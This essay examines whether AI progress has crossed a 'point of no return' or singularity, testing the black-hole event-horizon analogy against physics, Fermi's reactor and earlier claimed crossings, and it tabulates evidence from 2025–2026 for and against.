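The physics is right for a large black hole. The danger to a traveller is the difference in gravity between head and feet, which at the horizon is inversely proportional to the square of the black hole's mass. For a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun, the difference is about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, and it would kill anyone long before the crossing. For the one at the centre of the Milky Way, about four million times as heavy as the Sun, it is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, which is too little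 to feel. *The event horizon is near*, a blog post on naml.us, says that this difference rips apart anyone who gets near a horizon, which is true only of small black holes.

A traveller could cross the horizon without feeling anything, but a traveller who has not crossed feels nothing either, so the lack of sensation is not evidence either way. Altman's remark that the takeoff was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be" is equally consistent with a world past the horizon and a world that has no horizon.

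Physicists can calculate the radius of a black hole's event horizon from its mass, at about three kilometres per solar mass. They use general relativity, which they have tested on the bending of light, the orbits of stars and the gravitational waves from colliding black holes. An astronaut who knew the mass and her own distance could calculate when she would cross the horizon, even though she would not feel it. There is no tested theory that can locate a horizon in history from measurements such as the speed of AI research.

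The position of an event horizon also depends on the future, which users of the analogy don't mention. If a laboratory sat at the centre of a huge, thin, spherical shell of matter that was collapsing inward, every instrument in it would read normally, because the shell has no gravitational effect inside itself. Yet the horizon would start at the centre and spread outward before the shell arrived. From some moment on, the researchers would already be inside the horizon, because even light leaving at that moment would not get out in time. If the shell broke up on its way in, there would never have been a horizon.

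Events that nobody will be able to stop may already be under way. But in that sense, "we are past the event horizon" is a prediction about the coming years, and observations made in 2025 or 2026 can't confirm it. People who use the phrase to describe the present are making a forecast without giving a date on which anyone could check it.

Musk's point of no return concerns irreversibility, whereas Vinge used the black hole because an outsider can't see in. A process can have either property without the other. A person who jumps from an aeroplane can't go back, but can predict very well where he will be in a minute. According to naml.us, a horizon always seems further down to the person falling in. This fits the claim that people never reach a limit on prediction, but contradicts the claim that they have passed it.

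### What would show that there is no way back

If governments or companies slowed AI development and it stayed slow, that would show the process was reversible. A failed attempt would be some evidence of a point of no return, though it might have failed because it was half-hearted. Nobody has made a serious attempt, so there is no evidence of either kind.

Marcus argues that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that they don't mainly because of greed. He is right that it is technically possible, since large models run in data centres that need electricity, cooling and a steady supply of chips, all of which people control. But his explanation suggests that the process could be hard to reverse for another reason. A company that stops alone loses its customers to competitors, and a country that stops alone may fear its rivals, so those able to stop the process may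 have no reason to act first. Laws and treaties could change that, so the difficulty depends on institutions in 2026 rather than on a curve of technological progress.

A self-sustaining process can also be reversible. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago squash court in December 1942, is a clear example. As the team withdrew a control rod in steps, Fermi measured the neutrons and calculated in advance where the reaction would begin to sustain itself. The reactor produced only about half a watt, so nobody present could have felt it cross that threshold, but Fermi had a tested theory and knew from his measurements that it had been crossed. The team then pushed the rods back in and the reaction died away.

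For AI, the comparable quantity would be the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers when human effort stays fixed. If models kept improving at the same pace while developers withdrew their researchers, that would be good evidence that the loop sustained itself. Developers would have to try to stop the loop to show that it was also irreversible.

### Earlier crossings

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity had already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He wrote that the nineteenth century had every feature writers expect of a singularity, including technological growth too fast to extrapolate, a disorienting change in how people live, and vast inhuman systems that process information and control people. He identified those systems as markets and bureaucracies.

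This argument is partly a joke, but it works for two of the three senses of "singularity." Economic growth did shift to a much higher rate, and it's hard to imagine a forecaster in 1750 describing the world of 1918. The argument works less well for an intelligence explosion, because although a market can gather more information than any person, markets didn't design better markets in ever shorter rounds.

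David LePoire reached a nearby date by fitting a logistic growth curve to the history of physics. Its midpoint fell near 1925, the year Werner Heisenberg published the first version of modern quantum mechanics. A singularity at that midpoint marks the start of a slowdown, the opposite of what Musk and Altman expect. The curve also assumes a fixed ceiling estimated from earlier data, but machines that do physics could raise that ceiling.

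Anyone who applies the reasons that people gave in 2025 and 2026 to earlier periods gets still more dates.

| Reason for saying that the threshold is past | Other dates that the same reason gives |
|---|---|
| Tools help people build better tools (Altman, 2025) | About 1800, when engineers used accurate lathes to make more accurate lathes; the 1970s and 1980s, when computers helped design the next computer chips |
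| Machines are superhuman at many things (Musk, July 2026) | The 1940s for arithmetic; 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion |
| Machines produce results faster than people can understand them (Clark) | 1976, when a computer checked more cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem than anyone could check by hand |
| The world has changed beyond what earlier people could foresee (Shalizi) | 1918, and probably most centuries since for someone living a hundred years before |
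| Progress in a field has passed its fastest point (LePoire) | 1925 for physics; about 1990 for Modis's milestones |

Despite these comparisons, 2026 does stand out for the breadth of AI's abilities and the pace of its progress. A chess computer could only play chess, while the models that solve mathematical problems also write software and help to train their successors, and no earlier period saw anything like 32 major problems solved in six months. But the reasons in the table leave out both breadth and pace. A criterion that picked out 2026 and not 1976 would have to state how broad the ability must be and how fast the progress.

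机器之心 reports Clark's view that people may need tens or hundreds of times as long to understand this year's AI papers as machines needed to write them. In his short story published on 23 November and set in 2033, an international agreement forbids machines to use any principle they have discovered until people can explain it, and explaining machine science has become the highest achievement of human scientists. Researchers could make Clark's criterion precise by tracking the actual delay between each AI result and the first explanation that specialists can follow. Luke Sernau and collaborators cut the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof to about 76,000 within a week of its release. If such delays shorten because AI also helps with the explaining, Clark's threshold will recede, and if they lengthen from one result to the next, his claim will become stronger.

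The table below sets out how the evidence stands in December 2026 for each sense of the word.

| Sense | Evidence for a crossing | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | 32 of the 100 most-discussed mathematical problems fell in six months, against an earlier record of four in a year; AI development at Anthropic runs at about twice its earlier pace | World economic growth has not risen; the fastest gains are in fields where programs can check the answers; an exponential has no point to cross |
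| Intelligence explosion | AI finds proofs that people could not, and contributes to the design of its successors | No model met Epoch AI's staff standard on any task; people still set the goals and start each round of training; nobody has observed several rounds of compounding gains |
| Prediction horizon | Most forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in 2025 and 2026; some proofs arrive before anyone can read them | Altman's 2025 forecast of new insights in 2026 came true; most forecasts about GDP and employment were right; many of the errors were avoidable |
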